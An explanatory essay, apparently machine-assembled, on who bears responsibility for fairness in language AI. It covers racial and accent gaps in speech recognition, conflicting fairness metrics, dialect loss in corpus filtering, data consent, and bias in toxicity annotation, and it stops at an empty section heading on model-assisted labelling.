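# Who is responsible for fairness in language AI, and what organisations need in order to achieve it

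## What fairness and responsibility mean for a language system

Natural language processing (NLP) is computing with human language, written or spoken. It covers speech recognition, machine translation, text classification and the large language models behind chatbots. Developers usually build these systems by training a statistical model, which means fitting it to many examples, rather than by writing out rules for language. They then run the model on new text or speech.

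A language system can work well for one group of people and badly for another. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives the usual working definition of fairness in AI, which is that there is no discrimination against individuals or groups because of attributes such as race, religion or gender. This definition doesn't specify what counts as discrimination by software, how to measure it, or who is responsible for preventing it.

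### From collected text to a rejected applicant

Consider an employer that uses software to screen CVs. Four sets of people have shaped the outcome before any applicant hears back.

Data collectors chose and gathered the text. Some of it is general, such as web pages and books, and some is specific, such as the CVs this employer received over the past ten years. If few of those CVs came from women or people with foreign degrees, the model has little data for assessing new CVs from these groups.

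Annotators labelled each old CV as suitable or unsuitable for the post. They are often contract workers who follow written instructions. Sometimes the developer uses past hiring decisions as the labels instead, so the managers who made those decisions have supplied the labels without knowing it.

The model developer, perhaps a software vendor, trained a model to predict the label from the CV, compared several versions and kept the one that scored best on a test. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that runs the system on real people. Someone in its personnel department sets the cut-off (for example, the top 20% of scores) and decides whether a person reads the CVs that fall below it.

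The pipeline consists of data collection, annotation, model development and deployment. For any one actor, earlier stages are upstream and later ones are downstream. In practice the sequence is less tidy. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes developers who change the model repeatedly until it passes a threshold they set themselves, and who often start from a general-purpose model that another company has trained. One firm may also handle two or three stages at once.

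### A measured disparity: speech recognition

The best-known measurement of unfairness in language technology concerns speech. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through the speech recognition systems of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They matched the recordings for the speaker's age and gender and for length, which left 19.8 hours of audio, and compared each machine transcript with one by a human expert. Their yardstick was the word error rate:

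WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words that the machine substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words the person actually said. The error rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across the five systems, and each system's rate was nearly twice as high for Black speakers. The averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, then 23% of the Black speakers' recordings produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

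Koenecke and colleagues then tried to find out which part of the technology caused the gap. Speech recognisers of that period had a language model, which predicts likely word sequences, and an acoustic model, which matches sounds to words. Vocabulary could not explain the gap, since 98 to 99% of the words that either group used appeared somewhere in the systems' output. Grammar did not seem to explain it either. The researchers did not have access to the companies' language models, so they tested three public ones instead, and these predicted the Black speakers' word sequences slightly better than the white speakers'. Finally, they compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. Most of the systems still had error rates about twice as high for Black speakers. This suggests that the problem was in the acoustic models, and the researchers thought the likely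 cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data. They could not confirm this, because outsiders can measure a commercial system's errors much more easily than they can inspect its training data.

The study's white speakers all lived in California and its Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region could account for part of the difference in error rates. But in a sample of the recordings, errors rose with the number of African American Vernacular English features a linguist counted. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest of these features, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites. The disparity therefore seems to follow dialect more than race itself.

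These systems are now long out of date, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that anyone can download on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading set prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine models. The gap between Black and white speakers was statistically significant for every model except OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, which had error rates of 10.25% for Black speakers and 9.42% for white speakers. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.45% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. Reading a prompt aloud is much easier to transcribe than conversation, so comparing these figures with those of 2020 does not establish a fourfold improvement.

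Error rates also differ by accent. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error, so the gaps it reports are for the worst-served speakers, not typical ones. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish against southern British English) to 26 (Vietnamese-accented against mainstream US English). It shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. Newer systems were sometimes much worse. On one set, the error rate for speakers with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 percentage points between one system and the next.

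### What kind of harm is this?

A bad transcript is a harm of unequal service quality, because the product works worse for some users than for others. Two other kinds of harm matter for language systems. A harm of allocation occurs when someone misses out on a job, a loan or some other good because of a system's output. Boufaied and colleagues cite an Amazon recruitment tool that systematically discriminated against women who applied. A harm of representation lies in how a system portrays a group, and it is objectionable even if no particular person loses anything. An example is a translation program that turns every gender-neutral "doctor" into a man.

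The CV screener could do all three. It might reject good candidates from one group, misread CVs that follow another country's conventions, and write summaries for the recruiter that describe women's careers in stereotyped terms.

One kind of harm can also lead to another. Koenecke and colleagues warned that employers might use speech recognition to evaluate job interviews automatically. If they do, a service that garbles some candidates' answers affects who gets hired. Poor service can also hurt people in much the way a demeaning portrayal does. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that speech recognition errors left African American users feeling othered.

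### Three ways to measure it

Researchers have defined fairness in allocation with formulas. In these formulas, Ŷ = 1 means the screener shortlists an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant is suitable, and A is the applicant's group.

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The screener shortlists the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0. Suitable applicants have the same chance in every group, and so do unsuitable ones.
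- The four-fifths rule: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) ≥ 0.8, where b is the group with the highest shortlisting rate. This US guideline treats a lower ratio as a sign of adverse impact.

The measures can conflict when one group has a larger share of suitable applicants than another. A useful screener that gives equally suitable people equal chances will then shortlist a larger share of that group.

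Suppose each of two groups sends 100 applications, with 50 suitable people in the first and 30 in the second, and the screener passes 80% of the suitable and 10% of the unsuitable in both. This satisfies equalised odds. But it shortlists 45 people from the first group and 31 from the second, a ratio of 0.69, which fails both demographic parity and the four-fifths rule. The employer could lower the cut-off for the second group, but that would violate equalised odds.

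The 50 and the 30 came from the labels, which record past managers' judgements. If those managers underrated the second group, a screener that repeats their judgements will still satisfy equalised odds, because its errors are measured against those same labels.

Definitions of fairness also conflict outside hiring. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. If its positive predictions are correct equally often for Black and white defendants, its error rates cannot also be equal for the two groups. They recommend that developers, lawyers, policymakers and other stakeholders agree on a definition before development continues.

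Speech recognition has no shortlist, so researchers compare error rates directly, but the result depends on how they calculate the comparison. Ginjala and colleagues divided the error rate of the worst-served ethnic group by that of the best-served. By this ratio, an older model, Wav2Vec2, looked the fairest of the nine models at 1.58, although it got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B scored much worse, at 3.03, but made far fewer mistakes for every group, so a Black user would be better off with it. They advise reporting both the ratio and each group's raw error rate, which seems right because a developer who reports only one can pick whichever looks better.

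### Causing, preventing, answering, paying

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, which people often confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility is frequently conflated with liability, the legal obligation to compensate for harm, and that this loses much of what is useful in the idea. Pecorino's college course text, *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*, draws on the philosopher Deborah Johnson and separates several of the senses. Suppose the CV screener has been turning down well-qualified people who trained abroad.

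Many people helped cause this harm, including the annotator who followed written instructions to mark down foreign degrees. Whether someone helped cause a harm is a question of fact, and answering it does not settle who was at fault.

A duty to prevent the harm comes with a role and exists before anything goes wrong. If testing the model on different groups was the developer's job, a developer who skipped the tests failed in that duty even if the model happened to turn out well. From here on, "responsibility" means this kind of duty.

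Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) treats it as an arrangement in which an actor gives an account to a forum, which considers it and may impose consequences. A regulator that can question a vendor and order changes to its product is a forum. A published statement of principles does not create a forum if nobody is entitled to ask questions about it. Cooper and colleagues, who build on the same idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, point out that the people who must answer need not be the people who did the damage, so a company director may have to explain a model she did not work on. They also object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", because an algorithm has no moral agency and cannot bear blame.

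Liability depends on the law and does not always follow fault. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the damage its product causes even if nobody can show wrongdoing, while a party at fault is not liable if no law yet covers the harm. Anti-discrimination law covers some of the harms in this field, but it covers some stages of the pipeline better than others.

### The problem of many hands

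So many people contribute to the rejection of a single CV that it can be hard to say who is to blame. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed the same difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to decisions in so many ways that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected two familiar answers, hierarchical responsibility (whoever is at the top answers for everything) and collective responsibility (the body as a whole does), because he thought both distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily, and then to examine their excuses one at a time.

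The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Companies produce software in teams where no one person makes all the decisions, and the teams build on code that other people wrote. In Cooper and colleagues' account, many hands was the first of her four barriers to accountability. The others were the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and of blaming the computer, and the industry's practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

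Machine learning makes it harder to assign responsibility, Cooper and colleagues argue. A pretrained model is itself the work of many people, so a developer who adopts one also takes on the pipeline that produced it. Bias may enter through the choice of dataset and then grow during model selection, with different people in charge of each step. A developer can also describe any single wrong decision as the ordinary statistical error that every model makes. This excuse is more convincing than blaming a bug because it is partly true. Still, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through pretrained components as a technical challenge that people can address.

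Nissenbaum thought people could share responsibility without diluting it. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave cancer patients wrong doses and killed several of them. In passages reproduced in Pecorino's text, she wrote that a number of people "ought to have been answerable (though not in equal measure)", including the operator who denied that the machine could burn anyone, the software engineers, the quality assurance staff and the company's executives. How much each had to answer for depended on what they had caused and controlled, and where they were at fault.

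Under that test, each person's blame does not shrink as more people become involved. An employer that never checked who its screener was rejecting is no less at fault because the vendor also failed to test it. Nissenbaum thought that many hands did reduce the *sense* of responsibility in key individuals in the Therac-25 case. That sense depends on psychology and organisations, so changes in either might affect it.

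Her argument works best for people who had some control. An annotator who sees one CV at a time, under instructions from a contractor, may have had no meaningful control. The employer may be unable to find out what was in the training data, particularly when it rents the model from a company that rents parts of it from others. A Dutch research project that Pecorino's text also quotes set two requirements for dividing responsibility in such networks: the division should be complete, so that someone is responsible for every moral issue, and it should be fair. These requirements can conflict. Making the employer responsible for everything the screener does would be complete, but hardly fair to an employer that cannot see how the screener works. If each party is responsible only for what it could see and control, the division is fairer, but some rejected applicants may have no one to hold responsible.

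## Who decides whose language is collected

The people who assemble the training text choose where to get it, how to detect its language, what to throw away, how much of each source to use, and whether to ask or pay the people who produced it. They have more control than an annotator who sees one CV at a time, because a group whose language they leave out is missing from every later stage.

### Sources and language detection

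Most builders of large corpora (the collections of text that language models learn from) start with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies much of the web and publishes regular snapshots. Common Crawl decides which pages to copy, and the corpus builder decides which snapshots to use. Neither can include people who write little online or whose language is mainly spoken.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus of 365 million English documents that Google researchers built from an April 2019 snapshot of the web and used to train their T5 model. They looked up the server locations of 175,000 sampled pages and found that just over half were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The real gap is smaller because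 a Nigerian newspaper can rent an American server, but this method can't measure how much smaller.

Other builders relied on internet users to choose the text. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) analysed a public replica of that corpus and found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. Reddit's users in 2016 were 71% male and mostly under 30, and they did not know that the links they shared would be used to select training data.

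The choice of source also affects how a corpus portrays people. In C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, against 65.7% in paragraphs that mention "Arab". Dodge and colleagues found a smaller gap in C4's New York Times articles and no gap in its Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model built on T5 showed a bias in the same direction, although the researchers did not establish that C4 caused it.

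Next, the builder runs a program that estimates the probability that each page is in the wanted language. C4's builders kept only pages that scored at least 0.99 for English. A threshold that high can easily exclude pages in a creole or a regional dialect, or pages that switch between English and Spanish. The corpus builder sets the threshold, but the program's developers share the decision because they chose the examples of "English" the program learned from. These programs work less well for most other languages than for English, so builders of corpora in smaller languages start with a worse tool.

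### Blocklists and quality filters

C4's builders then deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was originally meant to stop a search engine's autocomplete from suggesting such words.

Dodge and colleagues measured whose English the blocklist removed, using a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data that assigns a text to the variety of English it most resembles. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Many of the deleted documents weren't obscene. When the researchers sorted 100,000 of them into groups by vocabulary, the largely sexual groups held 31% of the documents, and other groups dealt with medicine, science or law. The researchers also read some of the deleted documents that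 mentioned "gay" and found that 36% of these were neither offensive nor sexual.

"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora", a study of the web-text dataset C4, recommended that corpus builders stop using blocklists. However, speakers of African American English who later compared versions of C4 with and without the blocklist found more inappropriate and stereotyped material in the version without it.

Quality filters replace the word list with a statistical model. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained one to distinguish text it considered good (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit) from random web pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description as a logistic regression, which gives each document a score between 0 and 1:

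P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x records the words and short word sequences in the document, and w and b are numbers fitted during training. A document scores well if its wording resembles that of the reference texts. The formula does not measure whether the document is true or well argued.

They ran the filter on student newspapers from 968 American high schools. Average scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was small when the others were held constant. A doubling of local house prices, for instance, went with a rise of one percentage point. Together, the published coefficients imply a gap of about 12 points between a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, and one in a wholly rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. All the school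 and neighbourhood variables together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered more: opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food.

Better writing is unlikely to explain why the filter gives newspapers from richer schools higher scores. Gururangan and colleagues checked the scores against other standards of quality and found that the filter did not separate reliable news sites from unreliable ones. Its scores for essays in an English proficiency test depended far more on the essay question than on the examiners' marks (the correlation with the marks was 0.12). Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction. The scores mostly reflect resemblance to news and encyclopaedia articles, and people with access to newsrooms and publishers write much of that material.

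### What newer corpora contain

C4 and GPT-3 are now old, but *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured African American English in 12 open corpora released between 2019 and 2024. It made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which its builders filtered only lightly, and 0.007% in the original RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu, whose builders kept only educational pages, the share was 0.0009%.

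By their counts, C4's blocklist removed 37% of the documents in African American English, close to the earlier estimate. But without the blocklist, the dialect's share of C4 would still have been only 0.11%, so most of the shortage arose before this step. Many people who speak the dialect also write standard English online, so these shares do not measure how many Black authors a corpus includes.

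The measurements have a serious weakness. Both research teams used the same model to identify dialects. When three native speakers read a sample of the C4 documents it had labelled African American English, they often disagreed with it. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents the model had given a 50 to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it had put above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share of the dialect is therefore probably even lower than reported, unless the model also misses a lot of it.

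This also affects the paper's best-known result, that 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to discard African American English than white mainstream English. The test used web documents that the same model had labelled with at least 80% probability. If many of those were lists of search terms, a filter would be right to discard them. In a second test, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations between speakers of the dialect above song lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are rare on the web. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, and the evidence seems to support them.

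Much of the text that does get through represents the dialect poorly. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 documents in which they recognised the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the documents that the model had labelled as being in the dialect shared long word sequences with hip hop lyrics.

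All 12 corpora are open to inspection, whereas the companies behind the leading commercial models keep theirs private.

### Sampling, consent and payment

The builder also decides how much of each source to train the model on. Dodge and colleagues report that GPT-3's training data was about 60% filtered Common Crawl and 22% pages linked from Reddit, with the rest from books and Wikipedia. Builders base many of these choices on scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Popular benchmarks draw on academic exams and video captions, which contain little dialect, so halving the amount of dialect in the training data would probably not change the scores.

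Builders rarely ask the people who write web pages for permission, and researchers who study the problem don't always ask either. Gururangan and colleagues did not seek consent from the student journalists, many of them minors, so they neither trained a language model on the articles nor released them. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American English without its speakers' consent could expose them to new privacy risks.

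Payment matters most where little text exists online, because someone then has to record people and transcribe what they say. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) found that clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data collection, especially in India and in East and West Africa. Developers often gave the work to nurses, farmers or wildlife patrollers on top of their normal jobs. One community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month however well they collected data, and eventually lost motivation.

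### How neglected data causes trouble later

Sambasivan and colleagues, who worked at Google, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in 2020: 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in four African countries. They coined the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a data problem causes growing damage at later stages. By their coding of the interviews, 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a single project.

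A typical cascade began when someone collected data without knowing what the model needed. In one American conservation project, field staff forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes. The developer found out only when the data had made the model useless. In other projects the fault appeared after the system was in use, sometimes two or three years later. By then the people who had collected the data might work for another organisation, and the developer had often kept no record of their methods.

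The most common trigger, present in 54.7% of cases, was a mismatch between clean training data and messy physical conditions, such as dust on a camera lens. This has an obvious parallel in speech recordings but not in text. The other triggers apply more directly to language: developers lacked expertise in the subject (43.4%), collectors and developers had conflicting incentives (32.1%), and organisations failed to pass on documentation (20.8%). One developer of a tool to help students write admitted that the team had not considered students with different styles of English.

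All 53 worked in high-stakes areas such as health, credit and farming, and only five worked mainly on language. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts. The 92% is therefore not an estimate for language technology as a whole. The interviews are better evidence of why cascades happen. Practitioners won jobs and prestige by building models, but were rarely rewarded for improving data. The people who had to deal with a fault were often not those who could have easily prevented it.

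### Giving speakers control

In all of these arrangements, the corpus builder decides and the speakers, at most, find out afterwards. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) describes five levels at which people can take part in decisions about their data. At the first three, an organisation informs them, consults them through surveys, or involves them through public panels. At the fourth, they help to design the rules, for instance through a data trust, whose trustees manage data on behalf of the people it came from. At the fifth, a citizen-led board makes the decisions. An advisory panel can object to a collector's plans, but only the higher levels give people the power to stop them.

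Indigenous data sovereignty goes furthest in this direction. It is the principle that Indigenous peoples should control access to data about them and decide how others use it. At a summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig argued that Māori data should stay in Māori hands, and that people should treat it as a living treasure to look after rather than as property (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

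Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has a licence for its language tools and data that is named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku Media is the guardian of all the data that people share with it and remains the guardian of the Papa Reo API, which lets other software use its language tools.

The usual alternative is to publish everything for anyone to use. Te Hiku Media rejects this because most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public data, while others have them. It says that by simply opening access, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". This argument is strong because a free archive of recordings is much more useful to a company with engineers and data centres than to the villages where the speakers live.

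The licence changes who is responsible. A speaker who objects to some use of the recordings can complain to a known body, which can refuse permission. But the arrangement depends on the guardian's capacity. Te Hiku Media explains in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that it is a small team, cannot answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. A licence also cannot bind a company that gets Māori text from somewhere else.

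It is also less clear who could be the guardian of a dialect that has millions of speakers but no institution of its own. Deas and colleagues asked their three annotators which texts stereotyped speakers of African American English, and the annotators agreed no more often than chance would predict. A board for such a dialect would have to settle disagreements like these, and some speakers would reject its authority.

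### Unpaid participation and synthetic speakers

Organisations can also use community involvement to get free work. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call superficial involvement "participation-washing". They point out that many people already participate in machine learning by supplying its data, mostly without pay or acknowledgement, including Wikipedia editors and people who solve image puzzles to log in. Consultation is often brief, and companies may ignore what they hear. Sloane, Moss and colleagues also see a conflict between real partnership, which takes time and money in each new place, and the business model of software companies, which profit by selling one product in many places at little extra cost.

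They propose treating participation as work, which means asking for consent, offering a way to opt out and paying those who take part. A company that wants a partnership should make it long-term and give it its own budget. They also call Indigenous data sovereignty a promising development. A guardian that can refuse a company's request avoids some of their criticism, but not all of it, because a community organisation can also depend on unpaid speakers.

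Whitney and Norman argue that filling gaps with synthetic data can make a dataset look diverse when it isn't, which they call "diversity-washing". Their evidence comes from face recognition. Microsoft built a set of 100,000 artificial faces from scans of 511 people, of whom only 30 were Black men. When one of the authors asked a commercial tool for faces of random race, it returned mostly white ones.

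The other objection concerns consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies that collected data deceptively delete the models they trained on it. Those cases relied on people whose consent the company had failed to get. Such people are much harder to identify when a company trains on data about invented people, even though the generator learned from real people's data.

*Advancing Data Equity* (Cunningham, Shao and colleagues, 2025) extends both worries to language data, where they seem to apply well. A developer who asks a model to write a million sentences of African American English will get sentences based on whatever the model learned from, which may include rap lyrics and corporate tweets. Adding those sentences to a corpus would increase the dialect's share of it without any new speakers contributing.

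Synthetic data has legitimate uses, and Whitney and Norman don't want to ban it. They suggest that communities could generate their own, so that the people it represents decide what it should contain. Speakers of a small language could use it to add to a limited set of recordings or texts. But they would usually need an existing model to generate the data, and most of these models were trained on web pages whose authors never gave consent.

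## Who decides what counts as a correct label

Text often needs labels before a developer can train a model on it. A program that removes abusive posts learns from posts that annotators have marked as abusive or acceptable. Chatbot developers also ask annotators which of two answers is better or fairer, and train the model to give more answers like the ones the annotators prefer. Arzberger and colleagues (2026) point out that developers routinely treat these annotators as interchangeable, although whether someone finds a text fair depends partly on their experiences and culture.

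### From the client's guideline to the dataset

Suppose a social media company wants to label a post as toxic or not toxic. The post is in African American English, and in it someone greets a friend with a swear word.

The company, as the client, writes the guideline that defines "toxic" and lists the answers annotators can choose from. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) defined a toxic comment for its annotators as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition doesn't specify which people, and a greeting that pleases a friend might put off a stranger.

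The client also decides how much text gets a single label. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, one of whom had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team chose to label longer passages instead of single sentences because they thought annotators would agree more often, although three references to a woman's sex life might then count as one.

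A contractor or an online platform recruits the annotators, often using a test the client supplies. Goyal and colleagues gave their contractor 50 test questions with explanations. Candidates had to get at least 75% right, and the contractor took the highest scorers. The client's idea of a right answer therefore influenced who did the labelling.

The annotator then reads the post and picks an answer from the list. Reviewers check a share of the work, usually by comparing it with other annotators' answers or with "gold labels", answers that the client or its experts decided in advance. Finally, the client combines several annotators' answers into one, most often by majority vote. If three out of five annotators call the greeting toxic, the dataset may list it as toxic without recording that two disagreed.

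People who use the dataset later can seldom reconstruct these decisions. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at the main NLP venues between 2018 and 2025. Only 34.1% of the tasks came with published guidelines, and 24.0% with any information about how well the annotators knew the language. Where such details are missing, readers can't check whether the annotators were suitable.

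### African American English and toxicity labels

The best-known evidence that labels can be biased comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which studied two datasets of tweets then in wide use, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. Crowd workers, who do small tasks for pay online, had labelled both. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers later applied to C4. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

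The correlation alone does not show that the labels were wrong. The builders of the smaller dataset had searched Twitter for terms from a list of hate speech vocabulary, so its tweets in African American English may have been ruder than usual. But classifiers trained on the labels also made mistakes at very different rates for the two dialects. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset marked as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, against 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the larger dataset wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively.

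A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this, because the first classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). This is presumably because annotators had labelled most of the dialect's tweets offensive and the classifier repeated their judgement.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found a bias against African American English with every set. Goyal and colleagues report that even a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist nearly twice as often as white-aligned ones.

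Sap and colleagues then tested whether the instructions made a difference. They asked five crowd workers about each of 1,351 tweets, with separate groups of workers for three versions of the task. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third was prompted to think about the author's likely race. Workers without extra information answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. The figure was 33.1% for those who saw the dialect and 30.1% for those prompted to consider race. Workers were less likely to call the tweets offensive to themselves (26.9% without extra information), and only the prompt about race lowered that figure significantly, to 18.0%.

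So the client could change the labels by 9 to 12 percentage points just by rewriting the task. It is less clear that the new labels were more correct. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. This kind of experiment can't show whether workers understood the dialect or just became cautious.

Some annotators' answers seem to reflect prejudice. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) collected 173 annotators' ratings of about 600 posts and compared them with the annotators' beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

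### Does it help to ask the people concerned?

Goyal and colleagues at Google tested the obvious remedy, using annotators from the groups that the comments mention. Their contractor recruited three groups of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people and a control group who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans and another third mentioned LGBTQ people.

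The average differences were small. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.986 times those of the African American group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same ratio for the LGBTQ group was 0.957, a small but statistically significant difference. African American annotators were somewhat more likely than the control group to see an attack on someone's identity in a comment, but somewhat less likely to see an insult. The largest gap was for threats, where the control group's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American group.

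Averages can hide strong disagreement about particular comments. On 12.4% of comments, the African American and control groups' mean scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Two groups of five raters drawn from the same population would also differ on some comments by chance, so this figure overstates the effect of identity. However, 71% of the disputed comments mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about half of those on which the two means were equal. One disputed comment was "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." The control group rated it toxic in four fifths of its ratings, and the LGBTQ group in none.

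The researchers also trained a model on each group's labels. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detection, they measured the chance that a model would give a toxic example a higher score than a harmless one. It was 79% for the model trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels, 75% for the control group's model and 71% for the African American group's. The order was reversed on a test set of ordinary news comments. Identity-based recruitment therefore gave no general improvement. However, both tests judged the models against labels from annotators who had not been recruited by identity.

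These results don't contradict those of Sap and colleagues. Many of the comments were about African Americans, whereas the earlier tweets were in a dialect that many African Americans speak, so knowing the dialect matters more for understanding the tweets. The entrance test may also have narrowed the differences, because it admitted people who already agreed with the researchers about what toxicity is.

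### What a majority vote does

An invented example shows how recruitment and vote-counting can settle a label even when every annotator does careful work. Suppose 20% of a pool of annotators speak the dialect of the greeting. A speaker calls the post inoffensive with probability 0.9, and anyone else does so with probability 0.4. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator calls it inoffensive is then

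p = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

If five annotators answer independently, the chance that at least three call it inoffensive is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p = 0.5, this also comes to 0.5, so the label is a coin toss. Other panels give very different results:

| Panel of five | Chance that a majority calls the post inoffensive |
|---|---|
| No dialect speakers | 32% |
| Random draw from the pool | 50% |
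| Three dialect speakers and two others | 89% |
| Five dialect speakers | 99% |

Hiring more people from the same pool would not help, because a majority of 101 annotators would still be equally likely to call the post offensive or inoffensive. If only 10% of the pool spoke the dialect, hiring more people would make the labels worse. Five annotators would call the post inoffensive 41% of the time, but 101 would do so only about 16% of the time, because a larger panel reflects the pool's majority more reliably.

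The label also depends on how many objections are required. A cautious client might label a post offensive whenever at least two of the five object. With the original pool, this rule would reduce the chance of an "inoffensive" label from 50% to 19%.

Nobody in this example is careless, so retraining the annotators or replacing the slow ones would not change the label. Whoever recruits the panel or chooses the rule could change it, but they also have to decide whose judgement it should represent. The 99% figure is an improvement only if dialect speakers are the right judges of the greeting, which seems reasonable for a message between two of them.

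The gap between 0.9 and 0.4 is far larger than the average differences Goyal and colleagues measured, but no larger than the split over their most disputed comments. A real system has shown a similar effect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes jury learning, a method that lets the user choose the mix of annotators whose judgements a model should predict. Changing the mix altered 14% of the model's decisions about toxicity.

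### Labelling with a model's suggestions in view

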